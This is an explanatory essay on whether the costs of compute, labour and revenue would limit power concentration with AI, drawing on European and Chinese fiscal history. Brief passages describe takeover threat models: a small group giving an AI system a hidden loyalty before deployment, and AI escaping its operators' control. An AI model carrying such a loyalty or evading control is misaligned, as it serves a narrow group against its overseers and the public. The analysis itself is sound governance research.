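# Whether the costs of compute, labour and revenue limit the concentration of power with AI

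## How a cost can limit someone who seeks power

Power concentration happens when a small group gains control over decisions that many people or institutions previously shared or could block. Rulers have had to raise money to pay soldiers, officials and informers. The people who supplied the money or did the work could ask for something in return, as taxpayers did when they traded revenue for a say in government. Artificial intelligence (AI) may take over part of the work of soldiers and officials, but it requires chips, electricity and a great deal of money. Researchers disagree about whether these requirements would restrain a head of state, an AI company or a small group as the need for people restrained rulers. They disagree partly over what AI will be able to do and partly because they have different kinds of limit in mind.

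*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that leaders of large undertakings have to convince their workers that the aim is good or at least acceptable, and that leaders with AI workforces might not. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies the same reasoning to government. Police forces, intelligence services and armies can refuse orders, and they can overthrow a government or stand aside while others do so. Automation would weaken both checks. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about authoritarian states, because a regime can imprison a disloyal officer but cannot punish a disloyal AI system, and automation that makes its workers redundant also creates more disaffected citizens. Much of that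 argument depends on AI escaping its operators' control, which is uncertain. Fear of losing control could still matter, since 80,000 Hours notes that people who distrust AI may hesitate to use it to attempt a power grab.

A ruler who replaced an army with machines would depend on the few companies that supply the chips and computing capacity, instead of on many soldiers. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

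### Power and its three costs

Stead and Hobbs, following the sociologist Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They call a concentration of power "extreme" only when one actor or a small group severely disempowers most people and nobody can contest or reverse the result. Concentration of power differs from inequality of wealth, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts the two under one heading, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". A company that grew very rich without gaining control over anyone else's decisions would fit only the second half of that heading.

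Someone who seeks power with AI faces three costs: compute, labour and revenue. Compute is the processing capacity, supplied by chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. Labour is the work of the people still needed for control, and its cost includes their wages and whatever else keeps them loyal. Revenue is the income that pays for the other two. It counts as a cost because raising it usually depends on other people. A government that lives on taxes needs a population that produces something to tax, and a company needs willing customers or investors.

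Compute costs arise at two stages. Training builds a model, and the developer pays for most of it in advance. Inference runs the finished model, and every use costs something. Developers measure and price that use in tokens, which are small units of text or image data. A government that used a model to read every message its citizens sent would therefore pay roughly in proportion to the number of messages. Cheaper computation may not reduce total spending, because developers respond to the savings partly by training larger models. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, by the think tank IAPS, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that in late 2024 matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about a tenth of the training cost.

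### Budget limits and bargaining limits

A budget limits someone who seeks power when control costs more than they have. The economist Ronald Wintrobe built a theory of dictatorship on this constraint. In a review of Wintrobe's book, Caplan (1999) explains that a dictator has to divide resources between repressing opponents and rewarding followers. He buys loyalty as firms do, by paying followers more than they could earn elsewhere, and they stay loyal because he can take the extra pay away. How a dictator uses any savings depends on what he wants. Wintrobe (1990), in *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian*, contrasts a "tin-pot" dictator, who wants to stay in office as cheaply as possible and enjoy the proceeds, with a totalitarian one, who wants as much power over the population as he can get. On that account, if surveillance became cheaper, the tin-pot would spend the savings on himself, while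 the totalitarian would buy more surveillance.

A bargaining limit holds when the suppliers of an input can withhold it and are hard to replace. The actor may have plenty of money and still have to give way. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, set out the logic in general terms. A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants what B controls, and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere, once A has counted the cost of going elsewhere. Power is then the other side of dependence:

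Power of A over B = dependence of B on A.

Buyers and suppliers depend on each other, so a chip maker that sells most of its output to one government also depends on that government. States have exploited this kind of dependence. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, credits the economist Albert Hirschman with the idea that a large state can steer trade towards smaller partners and then use the dependence this creates.

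Emerson's rule implies a limit on what any supplier can win from a buyer. A rational buyer will concede no more than it would lose by going without the input or spend to replace the supplier, whichever is less.

### An example with soldiers and machines

An imaginary ruler with an income of 12 million crowns a year wants to crush a protest movement and needs 1,000 soldiers to do it. Each soldier earns 10,000 crowns, so the ruler can afford the total of 10 million. But when the order comes, 30% may refuse, which would leave the ruler 300 soldiers short. A bonus of 5,000 crowns each would persuade them, and the ruler can afford the extra 1.5 million. However, soldiers who would have obeyed anyway have good reason to pretend to waver. If the ruler can't tell who is pretending, all 1,000 have to get the bonus. The total is then 15 million, which is more than the ruler's income, so the ruler gives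 a milder order instead, a concession to the soldiers that doesn't appear in the accounts.

A second ruler has the same income but uses machines. Five companies each supply something the machines cannot run without: chips, memory, electricity, a data centre and an AI model. Each company charges 2 million crowns, so the bill is again 10 million. If one soldier had refused, the first ruler would have lost a thousandth of his force, but if one company refuses, all of the second ruler's machines stop. If each company has a 30% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all five deliver is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%.

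If every price halves, the bill drops to 5 million crowns and the budget limits the ruler less. But the chance that all five companies deliver is still 17%, because the ruler still needs every one of them. A company that wants money for its cooperation can also demand more, since the ruler now has 7 million crowns to spare instead of 2 million.

Suppose instead that prices rise by 10% from their original level, to 11 million crowns in total. Four interchangeable makers of each input also enter the market, and any of them can replace another at once. The ruler goes without an input only if all four of its makers refuse, and the chance of that is less than 1%. The chance of obtaining all five inputs rises to about 96%, so the ruler pays more than before but doesn't depend on any particular company.

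The 96% holds only if the makers refuse independently. If all four buy a component from the same factory, the owner of that factory can stop them all. Similarly, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) cites OECD analysis that overall market shares can understate dependence on specific inputs that are hard to substitute. Suppliers can also agree to refuse together. Emerson counts coalitions among the ways in which weaker parties restore the balance, because a coalition denies the stronger party its alternatives. For example, a ruler who could replace any one soldier within a day loses that option if the soldiers refuse together. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that buyers cannot qualify alternative suppliers quickly, so a ruler with four possible chip makers may have only one available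 this year.

The example also does not specify what the suppliers would ask for. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of society that its soldiers come from. Five companies, however, might ask for higher prices or a tax exemption. They would have real power over the ruler, but most citizens would not benefit from it.

A dispute in the United States shows what can happen when a supplier refuses. The Department of Defense wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, President Trump then told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation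 unlawful, though she wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court, ruling 2–1 on a designation under a different rule, allowed the department to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar contractors from using it in their work for the department.

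Anthropic could withhold its consent, but a buyer with other vendors could use one of them instead. Still, the officials' conduct suggests they did not think the company wholly replaceable. MeriTalk reports that days before the designation Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology, and that the government continued to discuss using Anthropic's newer Mythos model. Compulsion lets a buyer escape a bargaining limit without meeting the supplier's terms or finding another supplier, but few actors other than governments can compel a supplier.

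### Seizing power and holding it

Seizing power can be cheap. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, because they persuaded the rest of the army not to intervene. The plotters only have to pay once, and they can save or borrow the money. Suppliers have little time to react, and some have no way to stop so short an event. A chip maker cannot stop a weekend coup by refusing the next order, because the chips already in a data centre keep working. The electricity company could stop it if it knew in time, and so could the soldiers on duty.

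A regime has to pay for labour, electricity and inference for as long as it lasts. It also has to replace chips that wear out or fall behind those of rivals, and each new purchase gives a supplier another chance to set terms. A group that can pay for a coup may therefore be unable to pay for the decade of rule after it. But a group that has seized a state gains its treasury and its powers of compulsion, and can use both to find new suppliers or take over the old ones. 80,000 Hours adds that controlling one institution, even a powerful government, is still far from controlling all important decisions. If machines did all economic and military work, a regime would still need compute but hardly any consent from workers, and 80,000 Hours expects that strikes and uprisings would then lose their force.

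### Who pays which cost

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the possibility that AI could concentrate almost all power in a single country, a single company or even one person. It also lists several groups who might turn an automated army against a state: foreign enemies, staff at the companies that build the army, and leaders already in office. The costs of seizing power would differ among these actors.

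A head of state starts with tax revenue, an army and the law, but Stead and Hobbs observe that heads of state have relied on a coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. Heads of state also differ greatly in their access to AI. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, and American and Chinese developers built all fifty of the highest-ranked foundation models. Almost every other government uses the most capable models through foreign cloud services. A foreign company or state can cut off that access, and the government's own laws cannot compel either to restore it.

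An AI company has its own model, so no model vendor can refuse it access or charge it a markup on inference. But it cannot tax or conscript anyone. Its revenue depends on customers and investors, its leaders have needed the support of boards and senior executives, and it usually buys its chips and electricity from others. It is also subject to a state that can tax, regulate or seize it.

Money may hardly limit a small group inside a government or company, because the institution has already paid for the compute and the staff. Such a group needs access and secrecy more than money. It might, for instance, give an AI system a hidden loyalty before the institution deploys it, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe in their report on AI-enabled coups. The people who could stop the group are colleagues who might notice the plan, and they can do so only while the group still needs their help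 or their ignorance.

### Three positions

Writers on these costs fall broadly into three camps. Some hold that AI frees a ruler from needing people, because soldiers, officials and workers cannot limit a ruler by refusing to work if machines can replace them. Others hold that AI's material needs give outsiders leverage over whoever uses it, because chips, memory, equipment and electricity come through a supply chain in which, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* puts it, "no actor is fully autonomous". A third group holds that high costs favour the richest companies and states, because rivals who might have checked their power cannot afford to compete.

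## How the need for money limited rulers

War was the largest expense for most European rulers between 1500 and 1800. A king whose own estates could not pay for an army had to tax or borrow, and some kings had to share power to get the money. The same need for money led to a strong parliament in England but to taxation by force in Prussia, so the details matter when applying this history to AI.

### War, taxes and the growth of states

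*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) compares early European rulers to racketeers, who charge people for protection from dangers that the racketeers themselves create. Rulers used force to fight rivals abroad, to put down rivals at home and to defend their supporters. They also used it for what Tilly calls extraction, which means collecting the resources needed for the other three activities.

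In Tilly's idealised sequence, a lord wins control of a territory by fighting. To go on fighting, he has to take men, food, transport and money from the people who live there. He defeats or buys off the local rivals who stand in his way, and sets up tax offices, courts and police to collect these resources. The larger army and the new offices then make it easier to collect more for the next war. Nobody in this sequence intends to build a state. A ruler could not safely save money by staying out of war, because before the twentieth century a state that put little effort into war was likely to disappear.

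Rulers needed other people's cooperation. No monarch of a large territory could pay enough officials to reach every subject, so rulers relied on local magnates and bought their support with tax exemptions, honorary offices and claims on the treasury. Rulers also needed lenders. Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris in 1522, at 12.5% interest, for his war against the emperor Charles V. The Crown's failure to pay interest on its Paris bonds later helped to turn the city's merchants and professionals against it in the Fronde, the revolt of the mid-seventeenth century. By 1715 the French debt had reached about 3 billion francs, or eighteen years of royal revenue.

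Ordinary people could win concessions too. According to Tilly, when they resisted vigorously, the authorities granted guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, which restricted how rulers could later tax and wage war. Resistance achieved most when part of the elite joined. The gentry's opposition to Charles I in the 1640s changed English institutions far more than any popular rebellion of the previous century.

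Tilly uses the economic historian Frederic Lane's method to work out who gains from this business. If a prince spends 50 million pounds on armed force and can collect 75 million in taxes, he keeps the difference of 25 million, which Lane calls tribute. A self-interested monarch tries to make the tribute as large as possible, whereas citizens who really controlled the government would try to keep it small. If the same force cost only 30 million and taxpayers were no better able to refuse, the prince could still collect 75 million, and his tribute would rise to 45 million. Cheaper force would benefit taxpayers only if they could make him pass on the saving.

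Tilly's essay sketches a mechanism without testing it. He warns that it offers "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". The essay gives good reasons to expect bargaining but no way to predict who will win.

### Why some taxpayers won more than others

Dincecco and Wang (2022), in *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy*, quote the political scientist Margaret Levi's premise that "one major limitation on rule is revenue". In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), Levi assumes that rulers collect as much revenue as they can within several constraints. Taxpayers and officials may have enough bargaining power to demand concessions. Rulers also face the transaction costs of finding out what people own, negotiating with them and making sure they pay. Finally, rulers differ in how much they value future income, and one who expects to lose the throne next year has little reason to spare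 taxpayers now.

Because of transaction costs, a smaller tax can leave a ruler with more money than a larger one. A land tax that raised 100,000 crowns but cost 40,000 to collect would leave 60,000, while a customs duty that raised 70,000 but cost 5,000 would leave 65,000. Tilly gives the real example of Denmark, which could tax ships cheaply because they had to pass its coast to enter the Baltic.

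Taxes cost less to collect when people consent to them. Levi argues that people pay more readily when they trust the ruler to keep his side of the bargain and expect others to pay too, although the ruler still has to punish those who don't pay. A ruler who wants only revenue may therefore choose to share power to win consent, but this depends on how much it would cost to collect taxes without it. Dincecco and Wang point out that governments need accurate information about people and territory to tax, conscript and prevent rebellion. If a ruler could get that information cheaply by other means, consent would be worth less to him.

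Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, explain why governments concede more to some taxpayers than to others. A government that needs revenue may defer to the wishes of the people it taxes so that they are more willing to pay. The more easily owners can move their assets out of the government's reach, the more deference they can expect.

Suppose a king taxes two groups, landowners and merchants, at 20%, and each group earns 1 million crowns a year. He also wants to fight a war, which both groups dislike as much as paying another 10% of their income in tax, so their total burden is 20% without the war and 30% with it. For each percentage point of burden, landowners conceal only 0.1% of their income, because fields can't move, while merchants shift 2% of theirs abroad.

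| | Tax paid if the king fights | Tax paid if he does not | Gain from giving way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowners | 194,000 crowns | 196,000 crowns | 2,000 crowns |
| Merchants | 80,000 crowns | 120,000 crowns | 40,000 crowns |

The last column follows a simple rule:

Gain from giving way = tax rate × income × mobility × weight of the grievance.

Mobility here is the share of income that escapes for each unit of burden. It is 0.1 for the landowners and 2 for the merchants. The king therefore gains 0.2 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 0.1, or 40,000 crowns, by heeding the merchants. If the war is worth 20,000 crowns to him, he will fight it if only the landowners object, but not if the merchants do. The merchants have more influence even though they pay less tax.

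People who can leave gain this kind of influence, even if they are few. Bates and Lien conclude that particular sections of the private sector can gain control over policy, and that this helps to explain both the origins of democracy and its limits. A ruler can also weaken this influence by restricting movement. If the king's harbour guards made goods as hard to keep from him as land, merchants would have no more say than landowners. England fits the model only partly, because landowners filled most of the seats in its Parliament.

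### England before and after 1688

The Stuart kings, who ruled England for most of the seventeenth century, were short of money. In 1617 James I had a revenue of £450,000 and spent £486,000, according to North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*. Parliament offered taxes in exchange for limits on royal power, but for decades the kings usually preferred to raise money in other ways. They sold Crown lands, monopolies and titles. James offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number, then broke the promise and let the price fall to £220. His government also demanded "forced loans" from people who would not have lent willingly. In 1617 it borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year, but it did not repay the lenders until 1628.

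*Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox 2012) describes the period from 1603 to 1688 as a contest in which Parliament asserted its power over the purse and the Crown tried to escape it. North and Weingast observe that Parliament's refusals made matters worse in one respect, because a king without grants searched harder for other people's wealth. In the 1630s, higher customs duties almost made Charles I solvent without Parliament. In 1640, the government seized £130,000 in bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety.

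Parliament won only after a civil war, the execution of one king, the restoration of the monarchy and the removal of another king in the Glorious Revolution of 1688. North and Weingast think Parliament's supporters would probably have lost the civil war if the Crown had kept a standing army, as the French and Spanish crowns did. Taxpayers could limit the king by withholding money only because he lacked the soldiers to take it.

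Even a king who wanted to bargain had trouble making a believable promise, because once he had a loan he could gain by not repaying it. The prospect of needing another loan usually deterred him, but less so when he had other lenders or was fighting a major war that he might not survive to borrow again. North and Weingast note that Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, after Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. Philip IV of France took the wealth of the Templars in similar circumstances. In both cases lenders lost their protection when the ruler found replacements, as Emerson's rule about dependence would predict.

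Under the settlement after 1688, Parliament gained sole authority over new taxes and the right to audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. In return, Parliament provided enough revenue for William III to fight France. It set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. From 1694 the government borrowed through the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government had stopped paying interest to earlier lenders, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, which would have endangered the government's current funds.

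North and Weingast assembled figures from several sources to show the general trend:

| Year | Government spending | Government debt |
|---|---|---|
| 1618 | £0.5 million | £0.8 million |
| 1688 | £1.8 million | £1.0 million |
| 1697 | £7.9 million | £16.7 million |
| 1720 | £6.0 million | £54.0 million |
| 1740 | £6.2 million | £47.4 million |

By 1697 the debt had reached about 40% of national output, more than any earlier English government could have borrowed. The interest rate the new regime paid fell from 14% a year on its first long-term loans, in the early 1690s, to 6–8% by the end of the decade and 3% by the 1730s. North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to trust the government, since a borrower who wants much more money would otherwise expect to pay a higher rate.

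Other economic historians dispute the timing. They find that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and political instability, and that they moved together with Dutch rates. Britain also did not borrow more cheaply than European states that gave property owners less protection. In London, credit was already getting cheaper before 1688. Sussman, in *The Financial Development of London in the 17th Century Revisited*, found that the rate the city's own government paid fell by 3.5 percentage points over the seventeenth century, mostly in step with rates in Amsterdam.

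The critics have the better case on interest rates, because the fall came decades late and followed the Dutch pattern, which makes it weak evidence that the English constitution caused it. However, there is still evidence that Parliament limited the Crown. William III's government was borrowing on a new scale while it still paid 14% interest, and it needed Parliament's agreement to raise the taxes that backed the loans. The criticism does weaken the hope that rulers will share power because markets will soon reward them for it.

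### Philip II and the limits of bankruptcy

A king could run out of money and stay in power. Philip II of Spain, who reigned from 1556 to 1598, stopped payments to his bankers in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596. He borrowed again after each default and was still at war when he died.

The economic historians Mauricio Drelichman and Hans-Joachim Voth reconstructed the finances of Philip II of Spain in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* (2014). They argue that Philip was short of cash at times but not insolvent, because the revenue of Castile, his richest kingdom, could support his debts over time. He generally kept paying interest on his long-term bonds, which gave their holders a claim on particular taxes. He defaulted on short-term loans, which came mostly from bankers in Genoa. When wars cost more than he had planned or silver from the Americas fell short, he suspended payment on these loans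 and negotiated a reduction. Most of the banking families still made a profit overall, because the interest they earned covered their losses from the defaults.

The bankers did have power over Philip. Drelichman and Voth find that the Genoese lent together and refused new loans until Philip had settled the old ones, so he could not play one family off against another. The default of 1575 soon affected Spain's war against the revolt in the Netherlands. Unpaid Spanish soldiers mutinied and sacked Antwerp in November 1576, and early in 1577 Philip's governor agreed to send the Spanish troops away. Later that year Philip came to terms with the bankers. The troops returned, and in 1588 he sent the Armada against England.

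The budget limit was therefore temporary. It interrupted a campaign, and Philip lost control of his army for a time, but he remained free to start the next campaign. The bankers used their bargaining power to recover money and did not ask for a parliament or a veto over his wars. A supplier of money could put pressure on a king without doing anything for his subjects, as the five companies in the earlier example could with a ruler who relied on machines. By contrast, when Philip needed a large new tax after the loss of the Armada, he had to ask the Cortes, the assembly of Castile's cities, and in 1590 the cities agreed to pay but kept the right to decide how to raise their shares.

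### Why consent raised more money

British kings had to deal with Parliament and ended up with more to spend, which suggests that parliaments did more than make rule more expensive. Tilly reports that during the Napoleonic Wars British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income, almost three times the French level. John Brewer showed in *The Sinews of Power* (1989) that eighteenth-century Britain also had a large and professional tax administration, above all for the excise, a tax on goods such as beer. It was one of the most effective tax collectors in Europe, and the people it taxed had more political protection than most Europeans.

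Borrowing let the British government spread the cost of war over many years. Dincecco's *Political Transformations and Public Finances* (2011) shows that deficits grew in every major war between 1688 and 1815 and shrank when peace returned. In peacetime the government ran small surpluses. Lenders could expect repayment because Parliament kept approving taxes.

Control by parliament can raise revenue, and one explanation Dincecco and Wang report is that it leads governments to use public money more productively, so people resist taxes less. But Parliament only partly explains Britain's figures. As Tilly notes, Britain relied less than its continental rivals on expensive armies, and customs and excise were cheaper to collect than taxes on land. Low taxation was not a sign of consent, since Qing China taxed lightly without any parliament.

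Needing Parliament's consent restricted what the Crown could do but let it raise more money. In 1697 William III could, with Parliament's approval, spend more than four times as much as James II had spent in 1688. People in Britain gained more protection from arbitrary seizure, but France faced a stronger enemy. North and Weingast consider the new borrowing a necessary condition of England's success in the wars that followed. An AI company that accepted conditions from its investors in order to buy more chips would be in a similar position, with more systems but less freedom to use them as it liked.

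The people who consented to taxes were not always the people who paid them. Parliament represented owners of wealth, who could agree to an excise that fell on every household that bought beer. In France, some of those with power over the king obstructed a fairer system. The Company of General Farms, a group of private financiers, paid the Crown for the right to collect customs and sales taxes and helped it borrow. By the end of the eighteenth century, the Crown depended on the company so heavily that the arrangement severely constrained fiscal reform. A few financiers thus benefited from bargaining power that limited the king as genuinely as Parliament's did.

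### Taxation by force

Some rulers raised money without lasting consent. In *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe* (2013), Kıvanç Karaman and Şevket Pamuk tested the main explanations against European tax records going back to 1500. They found that under the pressure of war, representative governments taxed more easily in urban, commercial economies, and authoritarian governments did so in rural ones. This fits Bates and Lien's model, since a merchant's goods, unlike a peasant's field, can leave the country.

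In 1653 the nobles of Brandenburg, the core of the later Prussian kingdom, granted the elector Frederick William several years of taxes to fund an army. In return he confirmed their power over the peasants on their estates, who had no part in the negotiation. Within a few years he was levying taxes without the nobles' consent and using soldiers to collect them, though the nobles kept their power over the peasants. The nobles had been able to bargain while he needed their money to build the army, but once he had the army, he had less need to ask them again.

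Tilly calls Brandenburg-Prussia the classic case of a state whose military costs were high relative to its resources. To match the armies of larger neighbours, its rulers built an immense administration that brought military discipline and bureaucracy into much of German social life. The tight budget made the state more intrusive because the government had to extract more from each subject.

Russia's rulers faced even less organised resistance from taxpayers. Peter the Great, who was at war for most of his reign, introduced a poll tax on peasants and townsmen to pay for his army. Officials began to collect it in 1724, with help from regiments stationed in the countryside. Serfdom already tied most peasants to the land by law, so they lacked much of the mobility that gave English merchants their influence. Many still fled illegally to the southern frontier, and the government tried to bring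 them back. The treasury was limited mainly by how little a poor population could pay, but this gave the peasants no say in how the tsar spent the money.

Rulers could also avoid bargaining at home if someone abroad supplied what they needed. Dincecco and Wang cite research finding that international finance and exports of raw materials weakened some rulers' incentives to build an effective state. Oil income poses the same problem on a larger scale. Arms can also come from abroad. Tilly observes that in the twentieth century, clients of the United States and the Soviet Union could neglect their own capacity for war, concentrate on taxing and controlling their populations, and still survive. Such a ruler has to satisfy the foreign supplier instead of domestic taxpayers, and a government that rents its AI from a foreign cloud company is in a similar position.

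## How the need for officials, soldiers and informers limited rulers

A ruler with a full treasury still needed people to carry out his orders. In *The autonomous power of the state*, Mann (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without regularly negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. Mann gives the example of a Red Queen who can have anyone at hand executed on a whim but has trouble reaching subjects who are out of sight.

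Combining the two gives four types of state, which real states match only roughly:

| | Weak infrastructural power | Strong infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
| **Strong despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Infrastructural power has grown over the long run, helped by writing, coinage, better roads and the telegraph. Before about 1850, no state could tax people's income at source unless they, their neighbours or their kin consented. Despotic power has risen and fallen with no such trend. Mann observes that states could not keep techniques such as writing to themselves. Scribes in Mesopotamian temple storehouses developed writing to keep accounts, but by the first millennium BC traders and village priests were using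 simpler scripts. By then, trading peoples without despotic rulers rivalled the empires.

### Officials who could say no

A king who wanted to seize a merchant's goods needed soldiers or officials to do it. González de Lara, Greif and Jha (2008), in *Self-enforcing Constitutions and Economic Prosperity*, argue that the people who carry out policy can therefore restrain a ruler more easily than ordinary citizens can. These "administrators" include soldiers, feudal lords, self-governing cities, clans and tax farmers, who were private contractors collecting taxes for the ruler. Administrators weaken the state when they refuse an order, whereas citizens who rebel face it at full strength. Rulers therefore grant rights and political representation to the groups whose defiance would harm them most.

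Medieval Venice is one of their two main cases. The free men of the city elected a doge for life, and at first he had full legal authority over government and war. Several doges tried to become dictators, usually by attacking the great clans, but all failed, mostly because the clans resisted together. In 1172, after the murder of a doge who had mishandled a crisis with Byzantium, the city's assembly gave a Great Council the central role in choosing his successors. The leading families also guarded against one another with short terms of office, overlapping councils and nominating committees chosen by lot.

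By the end of the thirteenth century these families had made membership of the council hereditary, and they used their control of overseas trade to enrich themselves. Commoners still shared in the profits because the families needed them to man the navy. In Poland-Lithuania, the aristocrats who limited their king's power passed laws that led to serfdom. Administrators with power over a ruler use it to protect themselves, and they protect other people only when they need those people or happen to want the same things.

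The two main cases, Venice and England, are the Western states where constitutional government lasted longest, so they cannot show how often rulers broke free of powerful administrators. The elector of Brandenburg broke free of his once he had soldiers to collect his taxes.

### Why an emperor let his officials cheat

The Qing emperors, who ruled China from 1644 to 1911, claimed ownership of all land and faced no assembly or constitution. Yet they collected far less tax per person than western European governments. *The Paradox of Power* (Ma and Rubin, 2018) explains this with a model of a ruler and a tax collector.

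The ruler first sets how much the collector must send him and how much salary the collector may keep, and decides whether to pay for monitoring. The collector then gathers taxes, and may take more than he reports. Finally, the ruler decides whether to dismiss the collector and confiscate whatever income he can see. Dismissing him also hurts the ruler, who must find a replacement and whose other officials become demoralised. The ruler needs revenue to survive an invasion or a famine, but the more his subjects pay in total, the more likely they are to revolt.

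Suppose a county can pay 1,000 taels of silver a year before a revolt becomes likely. The collector will serve only if he expects to keep at least 100 taels, and dismissing him costs the emperor 40. If the emperor can see everything the collector earns, the emperor gains by confiscating any income above 40 taels. The collector foresees this and refuses the job. He would refuse even if the emperor promised him 200 taels, because nothing makes the emperor keep his word.

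The emperor does better by not monitoring how much the collector takes. He sets a salary of 30 taels, which is too small to be worth confiscating, and lets the collector charge unofficial fees. If the collector takes 370 taels in fees, he keeps 400 in total, and the emperor can ask for only 600 without risking a revolt.

A ruler who cannot legally seize salaries can offer the collector a secure income of 100 taels and keep 900 for the treasury. He will hire auditors as long as they cost less than the 300 taels they add to his revenue. Even unpaid auditors would be useless to the emperor, because honest officials would not serve for a salary he could seize. Ma and Rubin conclude that absolute rulers have less reason to build a strong administration, and that a weak one substitutes for a credible promise not to confiscate officials' income.

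The Qing record fits this account. Official spending averaged about 36 million taels a year between 1662 and 1849, with little trend, although the population nearly tripled and the territory nearly doubled over the whole dynasty. The Qing had 1,360 counties, hardly more than the 1,180 of the Han dynasty, which fell over 1,400 years before the Qing began. In 1712 the Kangxi emperor declared that there would be no new taxes on added people and land, and his government chose to stop conducting new surveys of both. Officials supplemented their pay with unofficial income, and Ma and Rubin cite the historian Chang Chung-li's estimate that this was 19 times their official income.

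Ma and Rubin also compare central government revenue per person, measured in days of an unskilled worker's wages:

| | 1700–1749 | 1750–1799 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Ottoman Empire | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Russia | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| France | 6.7 | 11.4 |
| Spain | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| England | 8.9 | 12.6 |
| Dutch Republic | 24.1 | 22.8 |

France, which they class as absolutist, came close to England in the later period, so a ruler's inability to make binding promises cannot be the whole explanation. The economist Tuan-Hwee Sng attributes China's low taxes to the size of the empire, which made distant officials hard to supervise.

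A failed reform is better evidence for the model. The Yongzheng emperor, who reigned from 1723 to 1735, legalised many unofficial fees and used the money to pay officials a supplement called "honesty-nourishing silver". For a while corruption fell and local services improved. But once the money appeared in the accounts, higher officials could take it, and increasingly did when the government was short of money. Local officials went back to hidden fees, and many resisted having their salaries raised.

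The need for officials therefore limited the emperor's revenue but did little to limit what peasants paid. It also left the dynasty short of money in emergencies. Its silver reserves reached about 70 million taels in the 1790s, and suppressing the White Lotus rebellion of 1796–1804 then cost nearly 150 million. The government covered such shortfalls by confiscating property, cutting salaries and selling offices.

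The emperors had another reason to keep their officials weak. Ma and Rubin point out that a ruler who depends on force will try to limit the military and financial strength of anyone who might threaten him, including his own officials. Qing officials moved to a new post every three to five years and could not serve in their home county, so they had little chance to build a local following. An automated tax collector would not need a secure income or regular moves between posts.

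### The rise and decline of the mass army

The number of soldiers rulers needed has changed over time. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected data on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before the railway, an army had to bring its supplies by wagon or take food from the land it crossed. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they stayed in one place. Trains could supply millions of men, and the telegraph let generals command them. States could then put as much as 10% of their population into uniform.

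Onorato and colleagues tested this by looking for years after which armies became larger or smaller. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways, in its Italian campaign. They shrank after 1970, around the time when cruise missiles began to let states hit distant targets precisely. The researchers found no significant increase after 1789, although many historians credit the French Revolution with inventing the "nation in arms". Countries with longer railway networks mobilised more of their people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer.

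The finding about railways is stronger than the one about missiles. Governments that expected a war tended to take control of railways and influence their routes, but with a few exceptions they did not build more track, so military plans probably do not explain the correlation. Onorato and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be as sure about missiles. A state that had already decided to rely on a small professional army might have bought missiles for that reason.

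Mass armies may have given ordinary people bargaining power. Onorato and colleagues cite research linking the twentieth century's mass wars to more progressive taxes and a smaller income share for the rich, and many scholars credit these wars with the growth of the welfare state. If governments made these concessions because they needed willing soldiers, a government that fights with missiles has less reason to make them. But conscription also let governments fill their armies with men who had little choice.

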